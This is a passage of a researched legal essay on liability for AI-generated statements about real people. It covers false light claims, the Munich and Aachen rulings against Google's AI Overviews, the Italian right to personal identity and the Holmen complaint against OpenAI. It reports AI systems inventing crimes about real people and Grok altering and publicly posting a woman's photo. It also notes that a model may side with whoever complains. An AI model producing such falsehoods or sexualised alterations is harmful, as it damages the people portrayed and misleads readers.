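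The most likely explanation is that plaintiffs have been suing over accusations, for which defamation is the simpler claim. Even the recent suits about exaggeration involve accusations. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, a federal court found that the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sergii Grybniak had sold unregistered securities but left the fraud allegations undecided, and he later settled without admitting them. He alleges that AI systems from Google and X then reported that a court had ruled he committed fraud, which overstates a real case but is still an accusation.

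Lawyers have also left out false light claims where they would fit rather well. According to the *Class Action Complaint* (2026) filed against xAI in January, a South Carolina woman posted a photograph of herself, fully clothed, on X. The company's chatbot, Grok, altered it to show her in a revealing bikini and posted the result publicly, where more than a hundred people saw it over three days. A public post is much more likely to count as publicity than a fax to 16 managers. Yet none of the complaint's eleven counts is for false light, and the "false impression" that she had posed for the picture appears under defamation. This may be good drafting, since California courts, for example, treat a false light claim as superfluous when it rests on the same facts as a defamation claim.

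KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* reports that xAI wants to move to Texas a proposed class action that four people brought over such images. The move would not necessarily change which state's law applies, but if Texas law did apply, the plaintiffs could not sue for false light.

The nearest AI case to Spahn's concerns the writing tool Grammarly. Schneider's *Grammarly Suit Flags Right Of Publicity As Key AI Issue* describes how users paying $12 a month could upload their work and receive AI-generated comments under the names of real people, including Stephen King and Neil deGrasse Tyson. Bloomberg's *Grammarly Sued Over Feature Touting Unwitting 'Expert' Feedback* (2026) reports that the investigative journalist Julia Angwin learned from another journalist's reporting that hers was one of the names. On 11 March 2026 she sued Grammarly's owner, Superhuman, which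 disabled the feature the same day.

Angwin relied on the New York statute that Hill and Spahn had used. *Grammarly Lawsuit Alleges Software Uses Names of Journalists, Authors* quotes her complaint that the company used experts' published work to "craft writing advice that these experts did not give". The advice was not Angwin's, and customers were paying partly for her name. A false light claim would have required her to show that a reasonable person would find this highly offensive. That is far from certain, because presenting someone as an expert is a compliment and much of the advice may have been sound.

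### Embellishment, praise and fiction

A model writing about a real person should not add scenes, thoughts, feelings or quotations that its sources do not contain. If a source reports only that the council suspended Orrelby, the model should not call her "devastated", since she may have been furious, or relieved that somebody was finally investigating. If the sources support only a short profile, the model should write a short one, even if the user asked for 800 words. For a eulogy or a retirement speech, the model can leave a marked gap and ask the family or colleagues for a memory to fill it.

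Developers should also count flattering inventions as errors when they test a model. A filter that looks for crimes and scandals will miss an invented award, and the person credited with it has less reason to complain. But a patient who chooses a surgeon because of an invented award has been misled about something important, and the surgeons who did win awards have lost out.

Fiction is different, because a reader who knows a scene is invented does not come away with a false belief. In 2018 a California appeals court rejected a false light claim by the actress Olivia de Havilland over *Feud*, a television drama that showed her giving an interview she never gave. The court reasoned that viewers expect some invention in such dramas, and that a reasonable person would not find the largely flattering portrayal highly offensive. Spahn's biography, by contrast, was presented as his life story.

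Satire can be lawful even without a label. In 2004 the Texas Supreme Court protected a satirical newspaper article in which a real judge and a real prosecutor jailed a six-year-old over a school report on *Where the Wild Things Are*. Some readers believed it, but the court held that a reasonable reader would have noticed the absurdities. The rest of the newspaper also gave readers context that is missing when a user copies a paragraph out of a chatbot and posts it elsewhere. A model should therefore put the label in the title or the text itself, not only in its remarks to the user. *Life* had such a label in its draft, but cut the two words and so presented a play as a report about the Hills.

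Labelling a sketch about a president arguing with his dog as fiction is enough, and refusing to write it would be silly. A label helps much less with a realistic story in which a user's named neighbour steals from a charity, because people who know the neighbour may wonder whether it is based on real events. The story would work just as well with an invented person, so the model should offer to change the name and any details that would identify the neighbour.

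## The Munich ruling on Google's AI Overviews and the German personality right

American law handles false accusations and invented details through two separate claims, defamation and false light. German law handles both under the general personality right, and it gives companies and associations a narrower version that protects their public standing. On 28 May 2026, the Munich I Regional Court (LG München I, 2026) relied on this narrower version to stop Google from repeating false statements about two publishers in its AI Overviews.

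### Two searches for a scam

The larger publisher owns 12 imprints and sells their books and magazines through an online shop, Verlagshaus24. The smaller one, GeraMond, belongs to the same publishing house. On 20 and 26 January 2026, somebody searched for the shop's name together with "Betrugsmasche", German for "scam". Google's autocomplete suggested that word to people who typed the name, so a customer who only wanted to buy a magazine could have made the same search.

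Both Overviews began with "Yes". The first continued that the shop "is known for dubious business practices" and the second that there were "indications of scams", in the English version in PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026). Between them, the two texts included these accusations:

- tricking customers into paid subscriptions without their knowledge;
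- demanding money from people who had already paid;
- billing for things like "Premium Gold" packages after phone calls that never took place;
- changing names and web addresses to make the business harder to trace;
- withholding digital content that customers had bought, and ignoring their calls and letters.

The system had apparently merged the publishers with other companies. The first source both Overviews cited was a law firm's warning about someone else, which did not mention the publishers. None of the linked pages connected them with the companies named in the Overviews. The publishers supplied a sworn statement that no connection existed, and Google offered nothing substantial against it.

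Their lawyers complained by letter and email on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which the lawyers then used. On 10 February a search still produced much the same text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. By the time of the ruling, the Overviews had changed and included a warning not to confuse the shop with a dubious company that appeared in similar contexts.

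### Direct and indirect interference

The publishers sought an injunction rather than damages. German law lets a claimant demand that an "interferer" (*Störer*) stop violating their personality right, whether or not the interferer is at fault. This makes the claim much easier to win than the negligence claim that failed in *Walters*.

A direct interferer causes the violation through their own conduct, while an indirect interferer knowingly contributes to someone else's violation, for example by helping people find it. *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries*, an analysis by the law firm TCI, explains how Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied this distinction to Google before AI Overviews existed. In 2018 the court held that a search engine listing links is normally an indirect interferer at most. It does not have to check pages in advance, and must act only after a specific complaint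 about a violation that is obvious at first glance. In a 2013 case about autocomplete, the court treated the suggestions as Google's own, but still held Google liable only once it knew of the problem.

Google argued that the 2018 rule should apply because an Overview only displays other people's information. It also argued that nothing the publishers complained about was obviously unlawful, since Google could not know whether the publishers had links to the other companies.

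### Why the text counted as Google's own

The judges disagreed, partly because the Overviews had wording and structure of their own. No linked page answered the search with a "Yes", grouped the accusations under a heading about the features of the alleged scam, or followed them with advice on what to do. Google had introduced the system and alone controlled its algorithms, so it was responsible for the result.

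On its own, this ground would cover almost any summary, including one that accurately condenses a false news report. The court gave more weight to the fact that the Overviews contained claims found in none of the sources. This is a better reason to treat the text as Google's, because nobody else had made the accusation, but it doesn't settle how to treat a summary that accurately repeats a false page.

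The court's last ground was that the publishers would otherwise have no adequate remedy. They could not sue the law firm, which had never mentioned them. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, they could not stop Google either, because establishing that two companies are unconnected takes some investigation. This argument is convincing against limiting the duty to obvious cases, but less convincing for liability before any complaint, since a duty to investigate every specific complaint would provide most of the missing remedy. The court accepted that a duty to check might arise only after a warning, but did not need to decide, because the publishers had warned Google both by email and through its form.

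The reasons for the 2018 rule also applied poorly to Overviews. Those reasons were that nobody can check the whole web and that the web would be unusable without search engines. But people can search well without a generated summary, and Google could have compared the Overview with the pages it cited without contacting anyone. The court noted that Google had not done so even after the complaints.

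Google argued at the hearing that users know not to trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The judges replied that under press law, a newspaper is responsible for a headline that makes a complete statement, even if the article inside corrects it, because some people read only the front page. The Overview was likewise complete in itself, and it gave no sign that it might be unreliable. The court added that the feature would lose much of its value if readers had to check every link.

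TCI notes that Overviews now end with a small grey line, "AI responses may include mistakes", but that it is unclear whether it was there in January. The firm recommends a prominent notice at the top. That may help Google in court, but it would have the same weakness as OpenAI's standing notices in *Walters*. TCI's more serious concern is that the legally safest system would never write anything negative about anyone, and so would be useless to someone asking whether an email is a phishing attempt. The ruling doesn't require such a system, because a warning that matches its source would pass the comparison the court had in mind.

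### An opinion that nobody held

German courts protect opinions far more strongly than false statements of fact, even when the opinions are harsh or unreasonable. The judges classified "known for dubious business practices" as an opinion because its factual and evaluative parts were inseparable. Google still lost on this statement because the opinion rested mainly on the invented connection with the other companies, and an opinion with a false basis deserves less protection.

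They also gave it less weight because an algorithm had produced it and it expressed no person's conviction. In their view, offering AI search is mainly a business activity and only secondarily a contribution to public debate. The Federal Court of Justice had reasoned similarly a month earlier, in its newspaper case about a meaning the author never intended. The Munich court said little about users' interest in receiving frank assessments.

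Most of the other accusations were damaging statements of fact, so Google had to show that they were true. It produced reviews in which customers complained of unfulfilled subscriptions and poor service. The court found nothing in them about people subscribing unknowingly, and held that anonymous reviews do not prove the remaining accusations.

### The order and its limits

The order prohibits the listed statements as they appeared in the two Overviews, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. It applies outside Germany too. Google argued that there was no longer a risk of repetition because the text had changed, but it had not given a binding promise backed by a penalty, and it could not rule out that its algorithms would produce the same claims again.

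The publishers lost on two points. One Overview had apparently linked them to a debt collection firm. That claim was not damaging enough to make Google prove it, and the publishers had not shown that it was false. They also objected to the statement that they sold subscriptions and collected debts by dubious means, but neither Overview contained it. A reader might have inferred it, but the court held that it can prohibit an unstated claim only if the claim is factual and the text forces it on the reader. Otherwise writers would have to anticipate and rule out every conclusion that someone might draw.

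This limit matters for the true but lopsided sentence about the suspension of Tamsin Orrelby, the imaginary bridge engineer. A court would have to decide whether the sentence forces readers to conclude that she falsified the inspections, or only makes that likely. (Italian law approaches such portrayals differently.)

The ruling is a preliminary injunction, so full proceedings could still follow. Connor (2026), in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*, reports that Google said it would appeal. Google told The Decoder (*Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable for AI-generated search overview*) that the case concerned "specific and narrow errors" and not the way Overviews work in general. The company had a month to appeal, and TCI wrote that it was not known whether it had done so.

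In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, Vetrugno sees German courts converging on the view that what a company's system generates is the company's own content. He cites a Frankfurt court that accepted the principle under competition law in 2025, and a ruling from Hamm that may go to the Federal Court of Justice. A Berlin decision issued four days after the Munich ruling makes this look less settled. A perfume maker had complained about AI answers that compared its scents with cheap imitations, and the court found that Google merely creates the technical conditions for presenting other people's content (Beckmann 2026, *LG Berlin II*).

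The two decisions are compatible. The Berlin court asked whether Google had used a trade mark in its own commercial communication, not who had made a statement. The comparisons in that case also came from other websites, whereas no source linked the publishers to subscription traps in the Munich case. But a court that wanted to protect faithful summaries could draw on the Berlin court's reasoning.

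### Grok and Campact

A Hamburg court had already dealt with a chatbot in September 2025. On 6 August, xAI's Grok replied to a user on X and listed several German organisations as heavily dependent on state funding. It included Campact, a political campaign group, and stated that a high share of Campact's money came from the federal government. It cited only "Tagesschau", a television news programme, and "Bundestag reports".

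Campact denied receiving any public money, directly or indirectly. LG Hamburg (2025) considered the claim damaging in context and therefore expected xAI to support it. The company had a chance to respond but offered no evidence, so the court treated the claim as untrue and issued an order prohibiting it.

In only a few sentences of reasoning, the court found that xAI had at least adopted Grok's posts as its own by presenting them on the account it operates. The court also rejected the idea that users don't take an AI's statements as fact, since Grok described its answers as fact-based, which would make users trust them more. That description counted against xAI, whereas OpenAI's warnings counted in its favour in *Walters*. It makes sense to apply both rules together, so that a company can't rely on a warning that its own product contradicts.

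Receiving public money is legal, and many respectable charities do it. But a group that campaigns against government policies has good reason to object if people think the government funds it.

### What the right adds for individuals

The publishers and Campact could defend only their standing as organisations. For individuals, the personality right also rests on the constitution's guarantee of human dignity. Individuals can use data protection law too, but the Munich court held that it did not apply to the publishers because they are not natural persons.

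In September 2026 a doctor won an injunction against Google in Aachen (Pfitzer, 2026, *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*). When someone searched for his name together with "Freistellung" (release from one's duties), Google's AI Mode, a part of the search engine that writes longer answers, attributed another former professor's suspension, criminal conviction and employment lawsuits to him. The doctor asked Google to delete the text on the day he learned of it, but Google declined. A lawyer's letter also failed. Nine days after that letter, the court prohibited three versions of the text, relying on the reasoning of the Munich ruling.

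The Aachen judges remarked that Google could have put the doctor's objections to its own AI, which would have identified the statements as false. This check is easy but risky, because a model may agree with whoever complains. Even a man who really had been convicted could use it to dispute a true statement successfully. Comparing the text with the cited pages, as the Munich judges suggested, would be safer.

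An American court could also treat a false claim that someone was convicted of a crime as defamation. The German personality right goes further when the falsehood is not an accusation, and the Federal Constitutional Court developed this protection largely in cases about statements falsely attributed to people.

In 1961 a German weekly magazine published an interview with Princess Soraya, the former wife of the Shah of Iran, about her private life, which a freelance writer had made up. The civil courts awarded her 15,000 marks, although the Civil Code allowed compensation for non-financial harm only in cases named by statute. The Constitutional Court upheld the award in 1973. It accepted that judges could develop the law to protect personality, and gave the magazine's freedom of the press little weight because an invented interview does nothing to help the public form opinions. The Munich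 court cited this decision when it explained how to balance the personality right against free expression.

Two decisions of 3 June 1980 deal with shorter statements. In one, Erhard Eppler, a Social Democratic politician, objected to a model speech that his Christian Democratic opponents had prepared for their campaigners. The speech claimed that he wanted to test how much strain the economy could bear, which he denied ever saying. The court rejected his complaint but recognised that people may decide for themselves how to present themselves in public. The personality right can therefore protect them from having words attributed to them that they never said, even if the words are not insulting.

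The novelist Heinrich Böll had a better case. After terrorists murdered a Berlin judge in 1974, the commentator Matthias Walden told television viewers that Böll had called the constitutional state a dungheap and had seen only the remains of rotting power, defended with rat-like fury. Some of this came from a speech Böll had given eight years earlier, but Walden had altered the words and dropped the context. The Federal Court of Justice rejected Böll's claim because it considered Walden's version a defensible reading of the original. The Constitutional Court disagreed. It held that freedom of opinion does not protect an incorrect quotation, and that a critic who offers his own reading of an ambiguous text must mark it as such. The court was strict because quotation is an effective weapon when the audience believes it is hearing the person testify against himself.

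The US Supreme Court considered a similar dispute in *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991). The psychoanalyst Jeffrey Masson sued over a profile by the journalist Janet Malcolm that quoted him as calling himself an "intellectual gigolo" and saying other things that were not on her tapes. The Court held that a deliberately altered quotation counts as a knowing falsehood only if the alteration materially changes the meaning. It found no material change in one quotation, in which Masson explained a change to his name by saying that it sounded better, when on tape he had said that he just liked it. The Court allowed five others to go to a jury, which eventually found for Malcolm.

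The two courts agreed on more than the results suggest. Like the German court, the Supreme Court refused to excuse an altered quotation merely because it was a rational interpretation of what the speaker had said, since readers normally take quotation marks to mean that the writer is not interpreting. The Supreme Court also treated tone as part of a remark's meaning, so a crude version of a polite remark could count as changing what it meant. But Masson was suing for defamation and had to show harm to his reputation, while Soraya and Eppler did not have to. If a model invented Orrelby's remark about wasteful bridge inspections, she could likewise argue in Germany that it gives the public a false idea of what she stands for, even if it did not harm her reputation.

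### Suspicions, inferences and quotations

A search for a company's name and "scam" expresses a suspicion, or perhaps only the influence of autocomplete. It provides no evidence against the company. A model should therefore answer from what it has found about that company:

"I found no report that Verlagshaus24 runs subscription traps. Some customers complain on review sites about subscriptions they paid for and did not receive. A law firm's warning about subscription traps concerns a different company."

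This would have been more useful to a worried customer than the original, and Google's later Overviews came close to it. An automatic "No" would also be wrong, since a new fraud may not have attracted any reports. If a court has convicted the company's directors, "Yes" is the right answer. When a question assumes guilt, such as "Why did Tamsin Orrelby falsify the inspections?", the model should correct the assumption before answering anything else, because otherwise even a cautious discussion of her possible motives will confirm it.

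The German cases also support marking inference as inference. The Munich court noted that a conclusion readers can recognise as conjecture generally counts as an opinion. But labels alone are not enough. One of the disputed Overviews was headed "Characteristics of the alleged scam", and the word "alleged" did not protect it because the connection it described was invented. A model should give the facts first and then say which part is its own inference: "Two articles describe an engineer of this name at the same council. They probably mean the same person, but neither gives her age."

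The norm for quotations should be stricter than the one in *Masson*. A journalist working from notes may have to reconstruct a sentence, so punishing every slip would be harsh. A system that has the source text can copy the words exactly, and ordinary software can check whether each passage in quotation marks appears in the cited page. The check won't detect a page that misquotes someone, so the model should still name the source. If the model has only a general memory of someone's views, it should paraphrase them, say that it is doing so, and not use quotation marks.

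If Orrelby never expressed the view, "Orrelby believes that most inspections waste public money" misrepresents her as much as the invented quotation does, even without quotation marks. A user may reasonably ask what she would think of a new inspection law, and the model can predict her view from her public statements. It should present the answer as a prediction, in its own voice, because someone could easily publish an answer written in hers as an interview.

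## The Italian right to personal identity: true facts that distort a person

Princess Soraya and Heinrich Böll were each quoted as saying things they had never said. The Italian right to personal identity also helps people when someone uses their real words, a genuine photograph or an accurate old news report to give the public a wrong idea of them.

Italian judges developed this right case by case from the 1970s. Pino (2006), in *Il diritto all'identità personale ieri e oggi*, defines it as the interest in not having one's intellectual, political, social, religious or professional character distorted in public. Distortion here means attributing to people ideas, opinions or conduct that differ from those they have shown in their dealings with others.

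### A photograph and an interview

The first case concerned two young people who had posed in country dress for a farmers' association brochure. In 1974 the referendum campaign against divorce used their photographs, presumably to suggest traditional values. Both of them supported divorce, and they were not married. Opposing divorce was a respectable position that millions of Italians held, so the campaign had not accused the pair of anything shameful, but a Rome judge recognised that it had misrepresented them. Lawyers now regard that decision as the start of the right.

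The leading case involved the cancer specialist Umberto Veronesi. A cigarette company took sentences from an interview he had given and quoted them accurately in an advertisement that looked like an article. In that setting, the words made him seem to favour smoking light cigarettes.

The Milan courts had treated this as a violation of his right to his name. In judgment 3769 of 22 June 1985, the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court of appeal, held that identity was a separate interest. People may demand that others represent them "with their true identity, as it is known or could be known" (translation from *Deepfake*, an article by the law firm Canella Camaiora). What "could be known" depends on ordinary diligence and good faith. The court protected the views and work that a person had already expressed in social life, and those that concrete and unequivocal circumstances showed the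 person was going to express.

Because the 1985 test includes the words "could be known", it compares a portrayal with what an honest and reasonably careful inquirer would have found. This matters a lot for someone whom the public knows only from one bad headline, because a portrayal that had to match only what people already believed could keep repeating that headline. A model's biography fails the test if it relies on one page and a second search would have corrected it.

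### How identity differs from honour, privacy and image

The court explained that a name identifies someone for civil and legal purposes and an image shows their physical appearance, while identity covers the whole personality they have developed in social life. People often violate someone's identity by misusing a name or photograph, but they can also do so through a lookalike or a fictionalised account of real events.

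Privacy protects what others have no right to know, but Veronesi had given an interview and wanted people to know his opinions. He complained that the advertisement misrepresented them.

A portrayal can violate a person's identity without being offensive, as it would have to be for a claim of injury to honour or reputation. In 1996 a court in Verona considered the case of a priest known for his work with immigrants. A political party had used his picture in its election propaganda, although he did not share its positions. The judges saw nothing dishonourable in belonging to a democratic party, but they still found that his identity had been violated. An American false light claim would have required the portrayal to be highly offensive.

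In 1994 the Constitutional Court held that Article 2 of the constitution, which guarantees inviolable rights, includes personal identity. It described identity as valuable in itself, whatever the person's merits and defects. Pino would rather base the right on Article 21, which protects free expression, because attributing an opinion to people interferes with their freedom not to express it. Either way, constitutional status lets judges weigh the right against the freedom of the press, which also has constitutional protection and can only be balanced against a right of similar rank.

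Parliament named personal identity among the aims of Italy's first general data protection law in 1996. Three years later the data protection authority applied the idea in the case of a widow whom newspapers had confused with her husband's first wife, and ordered a newspaper to correct its databases. Pino argues that the right no longer has any independent role outside data protection law.

### When an incomplete truth counts as false

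In a 1984 judgment on the limits of press freedom (*La «sentenza decalogo» della Cassazione del 1984*), the Corte di Cassazione held that journalists depart from the truth, even if each fact they report is true, when they deliberately or carelessly leave out facts so closely connected to the reported ones that they completely change their meaning. The court considered such a half-truth more dangerous than a specific falsehood, because the writer takes less responsibility for it and the subject finds it harder to answer, and therefore treated it as false news.

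That judgment concerned harm to reputation, but Pino reports that courts also treat half-truths and omissions as untrue in identity cases. An omission counts as untrue only if it misrepresents the person's personality as a whole.

The sentence "The council suspended Tamsin Orrelby in 2019 during an investigation into falsified bridge inspections" would probably fail this standard. It leaves out that Orrelby, the imaginary bridge engineer, had reported the falsification and that the council apologised and gave her the job back. The Munich court would have asked what the sentence forces readers to conclude, but an Italian court could look directly at the missing facts, without which readers could mistake a whistleblower for a suspect.

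The 1984 judgment also lists ways of damaging someone without stating anything false:

- putting a word in quotation marks to signal that it is a euphemism;
- placing facts about a person next to discreditable facts about other people;
- reporting trivial matters in an indignant tone, or with vague adjectives such as "strange" and "unclear";
- writing that something "cannot be ruled out" when there is no serious evidence for it.

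The court thought that writers used these tricks to avoid responsibility. A model can produce the same effect without that motive, for example by calling someone "controversial" based on one complaint. The court added that placing sentences side by side can mislead even when nothing in the grammar connects them. This supports the view that Bing's paragraph about the two Battles would have been misleading even without the word "however".

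### An arrest without an ending

A report can also become misleading while its text stays the same. In April 1993, during the corruption investigations in Milan, *Corriere della Sera* reported the arrest of a councillor from a small town nearby. The authorities later cleared him. Years later, the article was still in the newspaper's online archive, with no mention of the outcome or link to it.

He asked the data protection authority to have his personal data deleted from the article. The authority refused, and a Milan court agreed with it. In judgment 5525 of 2012, the Court of Cassation ruled that the publisher could keep the article but had to add a notice, in the text or the margin, according to Blitz Quotidiano, an Italian news site. The notice had to say that the story had developed further, explain what had happened, and give readers quick access to the details. The publisher had to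 add it even if the later news was available elsewhere on the internet.

The court distinguished this duty to update an incomplete report from the ordinary duty to correct a false one. But a later article in Blitz Quotidiano quotes the conclusion that news leaving out what happened next is "partial and not exact, and therefore substantially not true". It also describes a judge who thought the duty to update applied even more strongly to a defamatory article.

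A summary can easily confuse the stages of a prosecution. The English abstract of Citarella (2012), *Aggiornamento degli archivi on line, tra diritto all'oblio e rettifica*, calls the councillor in this case "originally condemned". This is probably wrong, because Blitz Quotidiano reports that the councillor was arrested and then cleared, with no conviction in between.

A model's answer can mislead more than the archived article did. Readers of the archive could see that the page dated from 1993. If a model rewrites the article as "he faces corruption charges", it presents the old charges as current.

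Search makes this more likely, because arrests often get more coverage than acquittals. Suppose that 40 pages report a man's arrest and only 2 report his acquittal. If a system picks five of the 42 pages at random, the chance that it misses both acquittal reports is 37/42 × 36/41, or about 77%. With ten pages it is still about 58%. Real search engines don't choose at random, and one that favoured recent pages would do better. A system that finds a report of an arrest can run a second search for the outcome, which takes little effort and seems a fair minimum for ordinary diligence.

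### Three sentences about an acquitted man

Oreste Valbrunini is an imaginary Italian architect. He was his town's councillor for public works from 1990 until 1994, when the police arrested him over alleged bribes for a school contract. In 1998 a court acquitted him because the payments had never taken place. He has since designed fourteen public libraries. A user asks a model who he is, and it answers:

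"Oreste Valbrunini is an Italian architect and former town councillor. In 1994 police arrested him on suspicion of taking bribes over a school contract. Prosecutors alleged that the builder had paid him 90 million lire."

All of this is true, and the model has even dated the arrest and attributed the allegation. A fair answer of the same length would be:

"Oreste Valbrunini is an Italian architect who has designed fourteen public libraries. He served as his town's councillor for public works from 1990 to 1994. In 1998 a court acquitted him of taking bribes over a school contract, four years after his arrest."

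The first version's most serious fault is that it omits the acquittal. Adding "A court later acquitted him" would fix that, but the allegation would still take up half of the answer. The second version gives the case one sentence and puts the outcome before the arrest, so a user who copies only the first half of that sentence doesn't spread the accusation.

Whether the model should mention the case at all is less clear, and depends on the question. The case doesn't belong in an answer about library design, but an explanation of why Valbrunini left office would make little sense without it. For a general biography, there are reasons on both sides. Mentioning an acquittal reminds people of the accusation, but anyone who searches for his name may find the arrest anyway and would then benefit from knowing how the case ended. If the only source is an old report about an otherwise private person,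 the model should normally leave the case out unless the user has asked about it.

When the case is relevant but a second search finds no outcome, the model should say so and date the report it did find: "A 1994 report describes his arrest. I found no report of how the case ended." It should not guess that Valbrunini was acquitted or treat the lack of news as a sign of guilt. If it does find an outcome, it should name it precisely. If the prosecution ended because a time limit had expired, calling that an acquittal would mislead readers in his favour.

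The space a model gives each event should depend on the person's life and the user's question, not on how many pages cover the event. This does not always favor the subject. If someone is a public figure only because of a fraud conviction, a three-sentence biography that devotes two sentences to their charity work is also distorted.

### What an Italian scholar makes of ChatGPT

In *ChatGPT, dati e identità personale*, Sapienza (2023) applied the right to language models soon after Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to limit its use of personal data. He argues that training separates a name from its context, so an answer may reflect a statistical association instead of what was on the original page.

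This is a particular problem for people whom a court has cleared. Reports of Valbrunini's acquittal would also contain the word "bribes", so even accurate coverage could strengthen the association between his name and the crime. However, Sapienza was writing about GPT-3.5, and his contrast between ChatGPT and search engines is less sharp now that many chatbots can retrieve dated pages. A chatbot that finds the acquittal can report it, as long as it doesn't omit the acquittal when summarizing.

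Sapienza also considers whether the law could treat everything ChatGPT writes as fiction, with a disclaimer like the one in a film. This would let people use and share the text freely, but he thinks it would fail to protect identity, because a realistic context leads readers to connect the story with a real person. He cites a 2008 dispute over a BBC crime drama in which a criminal character, John Garret, had a similar name and background to a former army officer, Jonathan Garratt. Garratt complained, and the BBC apologised and paid his legal costs. The fiction argument is even weaker for a chatbot, since someone who asks who Valbrunini is wants a factual biography.

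Correcting a language model is harder than correcting a newspaper archive, where the publisher can add a note to one page. Sapienza points out that a model generates its answers from probabilities, so nobody can correct it by editing one stored sentence, and removing a person from the training data may require retraining it. He suggests warning users that information about someone may be wrong or disputed, letting people correct information about themselves, and having the system give more weight to what they have verified.

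The warning would be more useful than a general disclaimer if it appeared only where there was a specific dispute. Giving extra weight to people's own corrections is riskier because, although it could help Valbrunini add his acquittal, it could also help someone else remove a real conviction. The model should treat a person's statement as a reason to look for the court record or a reliable report, and base the biography on what it finds.

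Sapienza argues that the law must also weigh the developer's freedom to do business. In his view, fabrication is a built-in defect of these models, so a strict duty to prevent it would change how companies develop and release them. This concern is reasonable for invented facts, but it is weaker when a system retrieves a page reporting an acquittal and then leaves the acquittal out of its answer.

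### Selection, self-image and criticism

A three-sentence biography omits nearly everything about a person. The 1984 judgment allows for this, because it covers only omissions that completely change the meaning. One Rome court went further in the same year and required the distortion to affect the essentials of the whole personality. Pino complains that judges decide case by case how much inaccuracy to tolerate, so nobody can predict the result. This is a serious problem for a newspaper deciding whether to risk a lawsuit, but a model can usually just add a few words. A workable check is whether readers would abandon their conclusion if they learned the missing fact. Learning of Valbrunini's acquittal would probably stop them from thinking of him as corrupt, but learning where he went to school wouldn't change their view of him.

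The right also doesn't entitle people to their preferred image. Another Rome court held in 1984 that a claimant's identity must be verifiable from objective evidence of the positions they have taken in society. Beliefs they have never shown do not count. A convicted fraudster who thinks of himself as a misunderstood entrepreneur therefore can't demand a biography that omits his conviction.

Some claims have stretched the right to personal identity a long way. The accountants' professional body sued because a report had described a lawyer in legal trouble as an accountant. A candidate for a professorship won a ruling that a selection committee's remarks about his age and publications had harmed his professional image, though an appeal court later held that the first court had no jurisdiction. Pino considers some of the case law close to grotesque. Developers would invite similar demands if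 they let people rewrite any answer they disliked.

The objection about critics is harder to answer. In 1981 a Rome court issued seven orders in less than two weeks over a referendum on the abortion law. The Radical Party and the referendum committee had complained that leaflets, newspapers and broadcasts misrepresented their proposal. The judges did not find a violation in every case, but Pino worries that such disputes make courts judge between political views. Under two decisions from 1980, courts can partly avoid this by testing the reported facts for truth and leaving the commentary alone. Pino doubts that judges can always separate fact from opinion that neatly.

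A model faces the same difficulty when it describes a politician's programme. If opponents predict that her tax plan will close hospitals, the model would misrepresent her by writing "She wants to close hospitals", but not by writing "Her opponents argue that the plan would force hospitals to close". The model should first describe the plan as she has presented it, then give the criticism and say who made it. It should not soften strong criticism merely because she would reject it.

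Historians also worry that people will use the right to remove true events from the record. Scorza (2016), an Italian media lawyer, warned of "a future devoid of the collective memory" that had nurtured democracy. The 2012 judgment largely avoids this danger because it kept the article and added the ending. The European Court of Human Rights took a similar approach in *Biancardi v. Italy* (2021). According to the case-law database Law and Pluralism, the ruling means that an online newspaper may sometimes have to remove an article from search results but has no duty to delete or anonymise it permanently.

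Since December 2022, people acquitted by an Italian criminal court have been able to request such de-indexing, according to DataGuidance's *Italy* (2023). The law also covers people whose cases ended without a trial. But the right is not automatic. In December 2025 the Court of Cassation rejected a professor's appeal over news that Google had left in its results. According to Il Sole 24 Ore, judges in such cases weigh the time that has passed, the information's public relevance, topicality and accuracy, and the person's role in public life. In another 2025 case, described by Canella Camaiora, the court ruled for a man acquitted of belonging to the mafia. Search results for his name still led to reports that nobody had updated.

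A model trained on an arrest report could still reproduce it after a search engine has de-indexed the page. A developer that learns of a successful de-indexing request should therefore test what its model generates about the person, even if the model no longer retrieves the report.

### Real words and old facts in a new setting

Context can change the meaning of an accurate, complete fact. In 2013 an Italian court considered a case about a local newspaper that had linked a man's terrorism conviction to the recent discovery of weapons from a dismantled group. Just Security reports that the conviction was many decades old and that the man had served his full sentence.

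The court ruled for him because commentary that revives such a conviction must have a direct and meaningful link with the recent events. If a user asks a model about a weapons find, the model should not add the names of former members unless evidence connects them with those weapons.

Quotations need similar care. Pino mentions a critic who complained that a publisher had promoted a book with a phrase from a review in which he had panned it. French criminal law has a related offence of publishing a montage of someone's words or images without their consent when the editing is neither obvious nor disclosed. Pino explains that moving a phrase into a context that changes its meaning can count as a montage.

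Suppose Orrelby told a council meeting, "Bridge inspections are a waste of public money if nobody visits the bridge." A model could quote her as saying "bridge inspections are a waste of public money", and software that checks quotations against their sources would find an exact match. The model should keep the condition and say that she was objecting to inspections that existed only on paper.

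## The Holmen complaint against OpenAI: accuracy as a data protection duty

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen from Trondheim in Norway, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, and had tried to kill the third. According to the answer, the boys had died in a pond near their home in December 2020, and Holmen had been sentenced to 21 years in prison. None of this happened, and nobody has ever accused Holmen of a crime. But the answer got his home town and number of sons right, and the age gap between the boys was roughly correct.

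As far as anyone knows, only Holmen had read the answer when he complained, so he had no obvious defamation claim. He turned to data protection law instead. In noyb's *Complaint* (2025), which the Vienna privacy group filed for him on 20 March with Norway's data protection authority, the only legal ground is the accuracy principle in Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR. (Norway is not in the EU but applies the GDPR.)

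Holmen had already written to OpenAI and received what noyb calls a template answer. The group asked the authority to:

- order OpenAI to delete the false output and fine-tune its model, meaning train it further, until it produces accurate results about Holmen;
- restrict OpenAI's use of his data during the investigation;
- fine the company.

Holmen did not ask for damages. This fits Binns and Edwards's view that someone in his position usually cares more about stopping the falsehood than about winning a small award.

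OpenAI did not respond publicly to the specific allegations. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen*, the company pointed to the web page where people can request corrections and said it was still reviewing Holmen's case. By then ChatGPT had changed. According to an excerpt in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Norway*, noyb believed the false answers had stopped because ChatGPT now searched the web when someone asked about a person.

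### How the story arose

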